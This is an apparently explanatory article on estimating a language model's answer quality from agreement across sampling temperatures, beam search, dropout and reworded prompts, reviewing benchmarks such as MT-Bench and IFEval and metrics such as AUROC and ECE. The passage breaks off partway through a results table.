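# Estimating the quality of a language model's answer from its agreement with itself across decoding settings and prompts

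## What a model's own variation can say about its answer

Self-evaluation, for a large language model, means estimating the quality of an answer using only the model that produced it. It is needed when nobody has a correct answer to compare the response with. For example, a company that uses a model to draft replies to customers has to decide whether to send each draft or hand it to an employee. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), software computes a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be good. If the score reaches a threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise the user sees "I do not know".

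One way to get such a score is to run the model several times on the same request while changing something that should not matter, such as the random numbers used to choose words or the phrasing of the instructions. The responses form an ensemble, and their agreement is how similar they are to one another or to the answer being scored. A single-response measure instead uses only one response, usually by drawing on the probabilities the model assigned to the words in it. Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one, so an ensemble needs to estimate quality better than a single-response measure by enough to justify the extra compute.

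### From probabilities to text

A language model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token. The software appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit.

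Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking for clarification and denying the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which the softmax converts to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time. Random sampling in proportion to the probabilities would escalate the case about one time in five.

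Temperature, written $T$, adjusts how random that draw is. The software divides every logit $z_i$ by $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The same four logits then give, in rounded percentages:

| Next token | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask to clarify | 4% | 14% | 21% |
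| Deny | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a high one spreads it across more tokens. Sampling divides by the temperature, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy or near-greedy decoding. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, practitioners typically find a good temperature for each application by trial and error.

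Top-k and top-p both discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$ and a temperature of 1, the toy system can only look up the order (0.76) or escalate (0.24). Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.8$, that group holds one token at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and three at temperature 2. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p because no fixed $k$ suits every position in a text, since the number of reasonable next words can range from one to dozens. In its experiments with GPT-2, sampling from the whole vocabulary did worse because tens of thousands of very improbable tokens together came up often enough to make the text incoherent.

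The system prompt is the part of the input where a developer gives standing instructions, such as to answer politely and in detail, ahead of the user's message. The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so rewording the system prompt can change the response even under greedy decoding. Once two runs differ in a single token, each continues from its own text, and the rest of the two responses may have little in common.

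The strongest commercial models no longer offer all of these controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and token log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Developers can still send these models the same request several times or reword the system prompt. Anyone who needs token probabilities has to use a model that exposes them, such as one with downloadable weights.

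### The probability of a whole response

The simplest single-response measure is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its response. For a request $x$ and a response of $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Each token's probability is at most one, so the product shrinks as the response grows. A response of 300 tokens at 0.8 each has a probability of $0.8^{300}$, or about $10^{-29}$. A response of 30 tokens at 0.6 each has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is some 22 orders of magnitude higher even though each of its tokens was less probable.

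The length-normalised form removes this effect by taking the geometric mean, the $N$-th root of the product. The long response now scores 0.8 and the short one 0.6. Much of the literature uses perplexity, which is the reciprocal of this score (1.25 and 1.67 here), so lower perplexity means higher confidence.

Normalising for length does not always help, because length sometimes carries information. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, tested four small models and found that responses that broke an instruction tended to be longer than those that obeyed it. On such data, the raw product of token probabilities gains some accuracy by penalising length. But the pattern depends on the instruction. Failures were longer when the request fixed how a response should start or end, or restricted its punctuation, while correct responses were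 often longer when the request concerned keywords or the language of the reply.

A high probability per token does not guarantee good text either. When Holtzman and colleagues searched for the most probable continuations from GPT-2, they got passages that kept repeating one phrase, and each repetition made the next more probable. A response caught in such a loop would have a very high length-normalised probability. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and these loops are much rarer in current models, but the finding shows that bad text can score highly on the quantity that many confidence scores start from.

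### Why agreement might indicate quality

Ensembles are older than language models. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, trace the idea to researchers who trained several neural networks separately, ran them on the same input and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Training several large language models for this purpose is too expensive, so researchers commonly run one model under varied conditions instead. A decoding-based ensemble changes how the software picks tokens, and a prompt-based ensemble changes the wording of the request or the system prompt but not the task.

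If a model has learned the answer well in training, it puts most of its probability on that answer and should return it again under a different random draw or a paraphrased question. If the model is guessing, it spreads its probability over several candidates, and different runs return different ones. A sample question in MT-Bench, a benchmark described below, asks for $f(2)$ where $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$. The answer is 0. If nine runs out of ten return 0, that is decent evidence for 0, but seven different numbers across ten runs would be a warning that the model may be guessing.

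This argument depends on two assumptions that its users rarely state. The first is that errors vary between runs. A model that misreads the question the same way each time will return the same wrong number ten times. The second is that good answers do not vary. This holds for $f(2)$ but not for another MT-Bench question, which asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Ten good posts could differ in itinerary, tone and nearly every sentence. Comparing meanings instead of wording doesn't solve this problem. Heo and colleagues give the example of two sentences about regular exercise, one saying that it strengthens muscles and the other that it reduces stress. Both sentences follow the instruction the researchers had in mind but mean different things, so a method that compares meanings would report high uncertainty about a request the model has handled correctly.

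Statisticians call the two sources of spread aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the task itself. Xia and colleagues include in it vague prompts and requests with several valid responses, and the blog post is a clear example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and better training can reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty matters for deciding whether to trust an answer, but an ensemble measures the two mixed together. The survey by Huang, Yang and colleagues explains that separating them is hard with a language model because nobody can practically check whether a given fact was in the training data, and because the decoding settings add noise. So low agreement on an open request could mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the request has many good answers, and the agreement figure alone can't distinguish the two. Ensembles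 are better suited to question answering, where most questions have one right answer.

Uncertainty describes the whole range of responses a model might give to a request, while confidence, in a narrower sense, concerns one of those responses. Suppose ten runs on the $f(2)$ question return 0 seven times and 4 three times. The request has a single level of uncertainty, but the answer 0 deserves more confidence than 4. A score that measures only the overall spread would be the same for both answers.

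### The benchmarks

Testing a confidence score requires responses of known quality. Instruction-following benchmarks provide them for open-ended requests, and they establish quality in two very different ways.

MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that range from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. In one, the user asks for a post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong language model, GPT-4 in the original work, grades the responses out of 10. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences matched those of people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. But in a test on ten maths questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in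 14 of 20 trials. Giving it a reference solution cut that to 3. When the researchers padded 23 answers with rephrased copies of the lists in them, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in two cases and GPT-3.5 in 21.

Vicuna-Bench came slightly earlier, from the group that trained the Vicuna chat model. According to LMSYS's launch announcement, *Vicuna*, GPT-4 generated the questions, the developers selected ten for each of eight categories (also 80 in total), and GPT-4 then rated the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. In *Self-Evaluation of Large Language Model based on Glass-box Features*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared ensembles with single-response measures on both benchmarks, using GPT-4's grades as the truth. A confidence score does well in this comparison by matching GPT-4's grades, including any that are wrong.

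In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which needs no judge because a short program can check whether an answer meets the prompt's requirements. It has 541 prompts built from 25 kinds of requirement. A prompt might ask for at least 25 sentences, forbid commas, require the entire output to be in JSON (a data format), or specify the closing phrase. To build the set, they attached one to three random requirements to a simple task, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the results by hand. The program counts the individual requirements a model met and the prompts for which it met all of them. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every requirement in 77% of prompts, and Google's PaLM 2 S did so in 43%.

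Even a program that checks responses can make mistakes. If a prompt requires a particular last line and the model prints that line in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also counts a response as correct if it would pass with its bold and italic marks, first line or last line removed. But the loose score can pass responses that should fail, since deleting a line can bring an overlong response under its word limit.

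The larger limitation is that IFEval checks only compliance. Heo and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise the solar system without naming any planet. The answer "Objects in space around a star" passes but is useless as a summary. A score could therefore do well on MT-Bench and badly on IFEval, or the reverse, without contradiction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a harder successor, IFBench, which extends the same approach to 58 kinds of requirement.

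### Measuring whether a confidence score works

Comparing confidence with grades out of ten requires a correlation coefficient. Three are common, and all run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely confidence and grade follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the answers matters. Kendall's is the share of answer pairs that confidence and grade put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders (some versions adjust for ties).

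The choice of correlation coefficient can matter a lot for raw sequence probabilities. Suppose four answers have grades of 4, 6, 8 and 9 and sequence probabilities of $10^{-40}$, $10^{-30}$, $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-10}$. The probabilities rank the answers in the same order as the grades, so Spearman and Kendall both equal 1. Pearson is only 0.68, because the other three probabilities are practically zero next to the largest. Benchmark size also matters. With 80 questions, a measured Pearson correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.65, so a gap of 0.1 between two methods may be due only to which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

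When each answer either passes or fails, as on IFEval, the standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Heo and colleagues tested the 2023 model LLaMA2-chat-13B on IFEval and measured an AUROC of 0.61 for sequence probability and 0.44 for perplexity. The perplexity figure is below chance, so bad answers had better perplexity than good ones slightly more often than not.

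AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model's confidence is calibrated, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are correct. To compute ECE, the evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

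A score can do very well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose two correct answers have confidence 0.99 and 0.97, and two wrong ones have 0.95 and 0.93. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But all four fall in the group between 0.9 and 1, where the average confidence is 0.96 and only half the answers are correct, so the ECE is 0.46. A user who accepted everything above 0.9 would accept both wrong answers, while a threshold of 0.96 would exclude them. If all four answers instead had a confidence of 0.5, the ECE would drop to zero and the AUROC to 0.5, and the score would not help a user choose between them.

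## Producing the responses by varying the decoding

With a fixed prompt, responses can differ only if the software chooses tokens differently or someone alters the network between runs. Developers can vary the responses in five main ways, which require different degrees of access to the model.

| Method | What changes between results | What the developer needs | Cost of $N$ results |
|---|---|---|---|
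| Repeated sampling | The random draws | Permission to send the request again | $N$ responses |
| Random top-k sampling | The draws, from a shortlist of $k$ tokens | Control of $k$ | $N$ responses |
| Random temperature | The draws and the temperature | Control of the temperature | $N$ responses |
| Beam search | The candidate text, with no randomness | Token probabilities | About $N$ responses, computed side by side |
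| Dropout | Which parts of the network are active | The model's weights | $N$ scorings of one response, or $N$ responses |

### Dropout and its origin in machine translation

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of quality estimation, or judging an output without a reference answer, well before chatbots were common. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried to solve it using only the translation model. They relied on dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training so that the network does not fit its training data too closely. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but leaving it on, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout, produces a slightly different network on every run.

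The researchers kept the dropout rate of 0.3 from training and ran each translation through the network 30 times, although they saw very little improvement beyond 10. On run $n$, the altered network gives the translation a score $s_n$, the average log-probability of its tokens (the logarithm of the length-normalised probability). Two summaries follow:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^2 - \text{mean}^2$$

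Professional translators had rated the same translations from 0 to 100. For Estonian to English, the mean had a Pearson correlation of 0.64 with their ratings, compared with 0.49 for a single run without dropout. For English to German, where nearly all the translations were good, the figures were only 0.26 and 0.21. On all six language pairs, the mean did better than the single run and the variance did worse. The variance alone can make a bad translation look reliable, because it is low when every altered network gives the translation a low probability.

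Fomicheva and colleagues also had the altered networks write new translations and measured how similar the wording was. One Estonian sentence says that people fish for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The model's translation was "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri", and dropout produced versions with a silver bullet, a carpenter and a chicken's gavel. For a sentence the model translated well, the dropout versions were nearly identical. This measure did better than the mean on the two language pairs with the least training data, Sinhala and Nepali to English. But it takes longer, because the model has to write 30 translations instead of rescoring one.

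Dropout works less well on large language models because developers typically train them without it. A translation network trained with dropout can still translate when some neurons are missing, so each altered version is a plausible alternative model. A network trained without it may malfunction, and the spread across runs then reflects the damage more than any gap in the network's knowledge. Huang and colleagues therefore applied dropout only to the embedding layer, which turns each input token into a list of numbers, in their 2024 comparison on MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench. The resulting scores tracked GPT-4's grades poorly. Huang and colleagues suggested that, besides the mismatch with training, repeated runs measure the model's general confidence about an instruction instead of its confidence in one response. That explanation fits runs that each generate a new response better than it fits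 the mean used in translation, which rescores one fixed text.

Dropout is also impossible on a closed model, because customers can only send and receive text and cannot switch off the model's neurons. Most work on language models therefore uses sampling.

### Repeated sampling and the choice of temperature

Repeated sampling needs the least access to the model and usually takes five to ten runs. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues used five in *Monte Carlo Temperature* (2025), citing earlier evidence that five give nearly the same results as ten. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra samples kept improving moderation decisions, but by less and less.

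The temperature has to be high enough for the model's uncertainty to show and low enough to keep out responses it would not normally give. Suppose each answer is a single token. On one request the model knows the answer and gives it 95%. On another it is guessing, and gives three answers 40%, 30% and 25%. In both cases the last 5% is spread evenly over 50 poor tokens. The chance that two runs return the same answer is then:

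| Temperature | Model knows | Model is guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 38% |
| 1 | 90% | 31% |
| 2 | 15% | 9% |

A temperature of 0.1 raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. The guessing model's lead of 40 to 30 becomes about 18 to 1, so its runs agree almost as often as they do when the answer is known. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability. The known answer is still 31 times as likely as each poor token, but there are 50 poor tokens, and together they take 62% of the draws. The runs then disagree on both requests, and agreement is little help in deciding which answer to trust.

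Random top-k sampling can reduce the second problem by cutting out most of the poor tokens. With $k = 3$ and a temperature of 2, the two chances of agreement in this example return to 88% and 34%. A developer can also vary $k$ between runs. However, a small $k$ can remove reasonable alternatives, and $k = 1$ is greedy decoding. Cecere and colleagues left top-k and top-p to future work, and there is much more evidence on temperature.

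A high temperature is more likely to introduce errors into long responses than short ones. If 1% of draws pick a poor token, a 10-token answer has a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance. Each poor token also becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Most studies of the best temperature use short answers, so the temperatures they recommend may be too high for a blog post.

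When the temperature is too low, responses to confusing prompts can vary as little as responses to easy ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis*, Catak and Kuzlu (2024) converted responses to points on a plane, grouped nearby points, and used the area around each group as a measure of spread. At a temperature of 0.25, Gemini-Pro's responses to easy and confusing prompts had nearly the same average area, 0.39 and 0.42. At 1.0, the areas were 2.5 and 7.8. Comparisons between temperatures are less reliable because the researchers also widened the grouping distance as the temperature rose, but they used the same distance for both kinds of prompt at any given temperature.

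Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical runs. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs at settings meant to remove randomness. The likely cause is that servers process several customers' requests together. Because this variation comes from the serving system, it is a poor substitute for sampling.

No single temperature has come out best across studies:

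- Cecere and colleagues scored answers with semantic entropy, which measures how widely responses spread across different meanings. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the best temperature was 0.6 for Falcon-40B and 1.0 for Falcon-7B-Instruct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, Falcon-40B did best at 0.3.
- *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (2024) found 0.3 best for Llama-2-7B on CoQA, which consists of questions about a passage.
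- In the content-moderation study, the best range was 0.7 to 1.0.

The best setting also depends on how the developer scores the responses. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA with paraphrased questions. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy increased from 0.58 to 0.73, while that of the paper's own score fell from 0.87 to 0.81. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) took its samples from intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. Its signal separated more accurate from less accurate answers by 23 percentage points at a temperature of 0.3, 17 at 0.5, 22 at 0.7 and 14 at 1.0. These results show no steady trend, and with only 300 questions per setting, they are weak evidence for any particular temperature.

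The clearest mistake is setting the temperature very low, where *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that sampling-based measures should not be expected to work at all. At high temperatures, a developer can limit the harm by keeping the answer separate from the ensemble. Cecere and colleagues judged an answer generated at temperature 0.1 and used the other responses only to measure spread, so users would never see the more random ones.

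A developer who has questions with known answers can use them to tune the temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that setting the temperature by fixed rules of thumb gave poorly calibrated scores. Optimising a single temperature improved calibration and how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The best value for one model and task may not suit another, so the developer has to repeat the tuning when either changes.

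### Using several temperatures at once

Monte Carlo Temperature avoids having to choose a single temperature by giving each run its own. The developer sets a lowest and a highest value, draws one temperature per run from that range, generates the responses, and scores them as usual. In their experiments, Cecere and colleagues drew five temperatures without replacement from a list of five (0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0). Every question therefore got all five values, so the experiments tested a fixed set of temperatures rather than random sampling from a range.

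They tested four models of 7 to 40 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. For each model and dataset, they used the test questions to find the best single temperature in hindsight, then compared the other methods with it. The ladder's AUROC was 3.8% lower on average. The AUROC was 5.3% lower for a fixed temperature that had done well on other models and datasets, and 5.9% lower for one picked at random. The ladder beat the fixed temperature in 63% of cases and the random one in 72%.

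The paper describes the ladder as statistically on a par with the best temperature chosen in hindsight, but some gaps are large. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy reached 0.75 with the ladder and 0.82 with the best temperature. For Falcon-40B on SVAMP, the ladder scored 0.78, ahead of both the best temperature (0.77) and the transferred one (0.65). So the ladder is mainly useful for avoiding a badly chosen temperature. With P(True), which asks the model whether a proposed answer is true, the ladder did worse than a temperature picked at random, with an average shortfall of about 9% against 6.5%.

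Other papers use the same idea. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) samples at several temperatures, compares every pair of responses, and suggests that the high-temperature responses could be used only to judge the low-temperature ones. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) generates logic programs with one sample per temperature, arguing that repeated sampling at a few fixed temperatures produces near-duplicates and misses the levels of variety in between. *When can you TRUST Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces TRUST (Temperature-Related Unambiguity via Similarity Tracking) scores, which measure how similar in meaning several outputs are, using only their text. The abstract claims that these scores strongly outperform standard methods but gives no figures, so their advantage over a simple ladder is unclear.

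### Beam search

Random sampling can waste runs when answers are short. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. When answers were two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the draws repeated an earlier one. Ten draws can also miss an important alternative. When asked what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, the model answered "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times, but never "tuberculosis", to which it gave a probability of 15%. Ten draws will miss an answer with that probability about one time in five.

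Beam search replaces the random draws with a systematic search. At each step the software extends its $M$ best partial texts by every possible token and keeps the $M$ most probable results. It ends with $M$ different answers $b_1, \dots, b_M$. Counting them equally would exaggerate the unlikely ones, so the researchers weighted each by its share of the probability the search had found:

$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j \mid x)}$$

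They then computed the weighted average dissimilarity between these candidates and the answer under test, on a scale from 0 (same meaning) to 1 (completely different meaning). In the Ferrier example, the model answered "breasts cancer", which is essentially correct because Ferrier died of breast cancer. Dissimilarity rose from 0.33 with random samples to 0.53 with beam search, so the fuller list of candidates from beam search lowered confidence in that answer.

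Beam search removes the luck of the draw but ignores every answer outside the beam. Let $m$ be the total probability of the answers it found, $d$ the gap in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside the beam, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of dissimilarity across all answers. Beam search then has the smaller expected squared error when

$$(1 - m)\,d < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}$$

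Fadeeva and colleagues simplify this to $m > 1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or about 84% for ten candidates, and 23% of their TriviaQA questions met this condition. They present the simplified rule as a guarantee, but it uses the largest possible $\sigma$ and can fail when $\sigma$ is smaller. Suppose the beam holds 90% of the probability and agrees fully with the answer, while everything outside it disagrees. The beam satisfies the rule, but its error is 0.1, while the typical error of ten random samples is 0.095. The case for beam search therefore depends on the experiments.

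Those used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how well a confidence score picks out bad answers to reject. Rejecting at random gives 0, and rejecting the worst answers first gives 1. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the dissimilarity score gave these results (the caption names another metric, but the averages match the paper's prediction–rejection figures):

| Dataset | Kind of question | Random samples | Beam search |
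|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Web Questions | General knowledge | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| CoQA | About a given passage | 0.578 | 0.600 |
| HotpotQA | About given passages | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice | 0.561 | 0.595 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.545 | 0.604 |

Averaged over the datasets, beam search helped all six models tested, by between 0.001 and 0.046. The gains were largest on multiple-choice questions and small on general knowledge, and on HotpotQA beam search made the results worse. On smaller subsets of TriviaQA and CoQA, beam search also beat random sampling at every temperature from 0.7 to 1.7, even after the researchers reweighted the samples to correct for the temperature. Five candidates gave most of the benefit on TriviaQA, and two did on ARC-Challenge.

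The advantage disappears once answers reach about seven tokens, because random samples of that length seldom repeat. Responses on MT-Bench are often hundreds of tokens long, and the study tested no answers longer than 20 tokens. Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text led GPT-2 into repetitive loops. Beam search is therefore a good choice for short factual answers when the model's probabilities are available, but there is little reason to expect it to help with open-ended instructions.

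### Confident errors survive a change of decoding

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests that changing the temperature implicitly creates different models, much as dropout does. The comparison is loose because dropout changes the network's calculations, and so can change which token is most probable, while temperature only rescales the logits the network outputs. At any given point in a text, the most probable token is the same at every temperature.

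In an illustration by Fadeeva and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria assigns a probability of 90% to Canberra and 7% to the correct answer, Melbourne. Ten random samples would contain Canberra nine times on average, and all ten would be Canberra about a third of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 still leaves Canberra at 63%. Beam search finds Melbourne but gives it a weight of only 0.07. All these methods draw on the same distribution, so they all yield high confidence in the wrong city. Rewording the question changes the distribution itself, so it may expose the error.

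## Producing the responses by varying the prompt

To build a prompt-based ensemble, a developer runs the model on several versions of a request that have the same correct answer and checks whether the model's answer stays the same. For example, a model that names Canberra as the capital of Victoria may still answer Melbourne when asked which city houses Victoria's parliament.

Some errors persist when the prompt is reworded. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses the shift in a model's answers across equivalent prompts as a sign of confidence, and calls a case "biased" when the model is wrong under every version. An ensemble of these prompts gives high confidence to such errors. The paper calls a case "brittle" when the model usually answers correctly but is sensitive to the wording. An ensemble can then lower confidence in a correct answer.

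### What a developer can change

The usual ways to vary a prompt are to paraphrase the request, swap the system prompt or add tokens that should not affect the answer. In the examples below, the paraphrase comes from *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025), and the other two changes come from *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

| Change | Original | New version |
|---|---|---|
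| Paraphrase | Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour? | Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain? |
| System prompt from a pool | You are a helpful assistant | You are a friendly assistant |
| Added tokens | Any question | The same question with extra question marks, an ellipsis or a line break |

Changing the system prompt or adding a line break leaves the question's wording intact, so it is less likely to change the meaning than a paraphrase, which can replace most of the words. But it may also have less effect on the model's probabilities. Paraphrases take little work to produce. Gao and colleagues generated all their paraphrases of a request with a single call to ChatGPT, which they instructed to keep questions as questions.

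When a prompt contains data, another option is to vary the data's format. Ordinary software can convert a table between comma-separated values, HTML and JSON without losing any content. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) varies the format this way and compares the result with scores based on repeated sampling.

### Keeping the task the same

A variation should change the wording of the prompt but not the task. A developer can test this by checking whether every good response to the original prompt would be equally good for the new version, and vice versa. Adding extra question marks passes this test. Changing "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words" in a request for a blog post fails, because a 600-word post satisfies only the "at least 400 words" version. If a variation fails, the responses may differ because the model is following different instructions,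 and the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty will include that difference.

Varying the system prompt can easily make correct answers seem to disagree. Huang and colleagues drew from a pool of seven system prompts in their comparison on MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench. One simply describes an assistant that gives helpful and honest answers, while another tells the model to provide "as much detail as possible". If asked for $f(2)$, the model might return a single number under the first and a page of working under the second. Both could be correct, but their textual similarity would be low, and the longer response would have a far lower sequence probability.

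The pool also contains two prompts that call for opposite responses to sensitive requests. One describes an assistant that never refuses a request, whatever its legality or morality, and the other describes one that always declines unethical or controversial topics. Huang and colleagues chose a prompt at random for each of ten runs, which covers only five or six of the seven prompts on average. A request's score could therefore differ just because the more demanding prompts were chosen.

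A system prompt can affect quality as well as style. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three system prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that described a particular user, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, and told the model to adjust its responses to that person. Some of these prompts reduced reliability on the instruction-following benchmark described below by up to 8.2%. The finance-manager prompt clearly reduced Qwen3-8B's reliability but made little or no difference to Llama 3.3 70B's, so a pool of prompts that doesn't lower one model's quality may still lower another's. Telling the models that they were highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

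Paraphrases more often fail by losing a detail. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) reworded robot commands, including one to pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin. A version that left out the ramekin might send the robot to the wrong bowl. They therefore told GPT-4o-mini to add no steps, drop no essential details and consider the context before substituting a synonym.

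Dong and colleagues also had a language model check each new prompt against the code that would grade the response. This check caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with planted errors. Gao and colleagues instead gave less weight to prompts that differed more from the original, to allow for poor paraphrases. But a paraphrase can keep the meaning and still be harder for the model. *Is This Your Final Answer?* cites evidence that accuracy drops significantly when a language model paraphrases the questions, so some of the disagreement in an ensemble may come from the paraphrases.

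### Early evidence from SPUQ

SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification) sends the model the original request and several altered versions, which can have a new wording, a new temperature or both. It then usually scores the original answer by its similarity to the other responses.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, all now several generations old. They used four question-answering datasets: CoQA; StrategyQA and BoolQ, which have yes-or-no answers; and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. They also used XSUM, where the task is to summarize a news article in one sentence.

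On the question-answering datasets, ECE was on average about 50% lower than with baselines such as repeated sampling and asking the model how confident it was. The reduction ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On XSUM, ECE fell from 0.393 with repeated sampling to 0.214 for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, but the improvement is encouraging because a news article has many acceptable summaries. Using more altered versions of the prompt improved results up to about five versions, after which they levelled off. Paraphrasing the prompt gave the lowest ECE in more than half of the test cases, ahead of adding tokens and changing the system prompt.

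Rewording accounts for only part of the improvement. The researchers chose the settings for each model and dataset using 30 questions with known answers, and they could also choose a higher temperature. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, they repeated the tuning five times with different questions. They raised the temperature from its starting value of 0.7 every time, to 1.0 in three rounds and 2.0 in the other two. Higher temperatures tended to reduce ECE across the other settings, although choosing the temperature at random did not help.

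ECE can also fall if an overconfident score drops for every answer, right or wrong. That is probably not the whole explanation, because SPUQ also had the highest correlation between confidence and accuracy in most cases. But these results can't show how much a developer gains by using a given number of samples for new wordings instead of repeats.

### New wordings compared with repeats

Cox and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed total number of samples in different ways. They ran each experiment five times, using GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. GPT-3.5 also graded the answers against the reference answers.

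Their main score, total embedding variance, represents each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together. It adds up the variance along every dimension, and a higher total means lower confidence. The AUROC for each division was:

| Samples | Wordings × repeats | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
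| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
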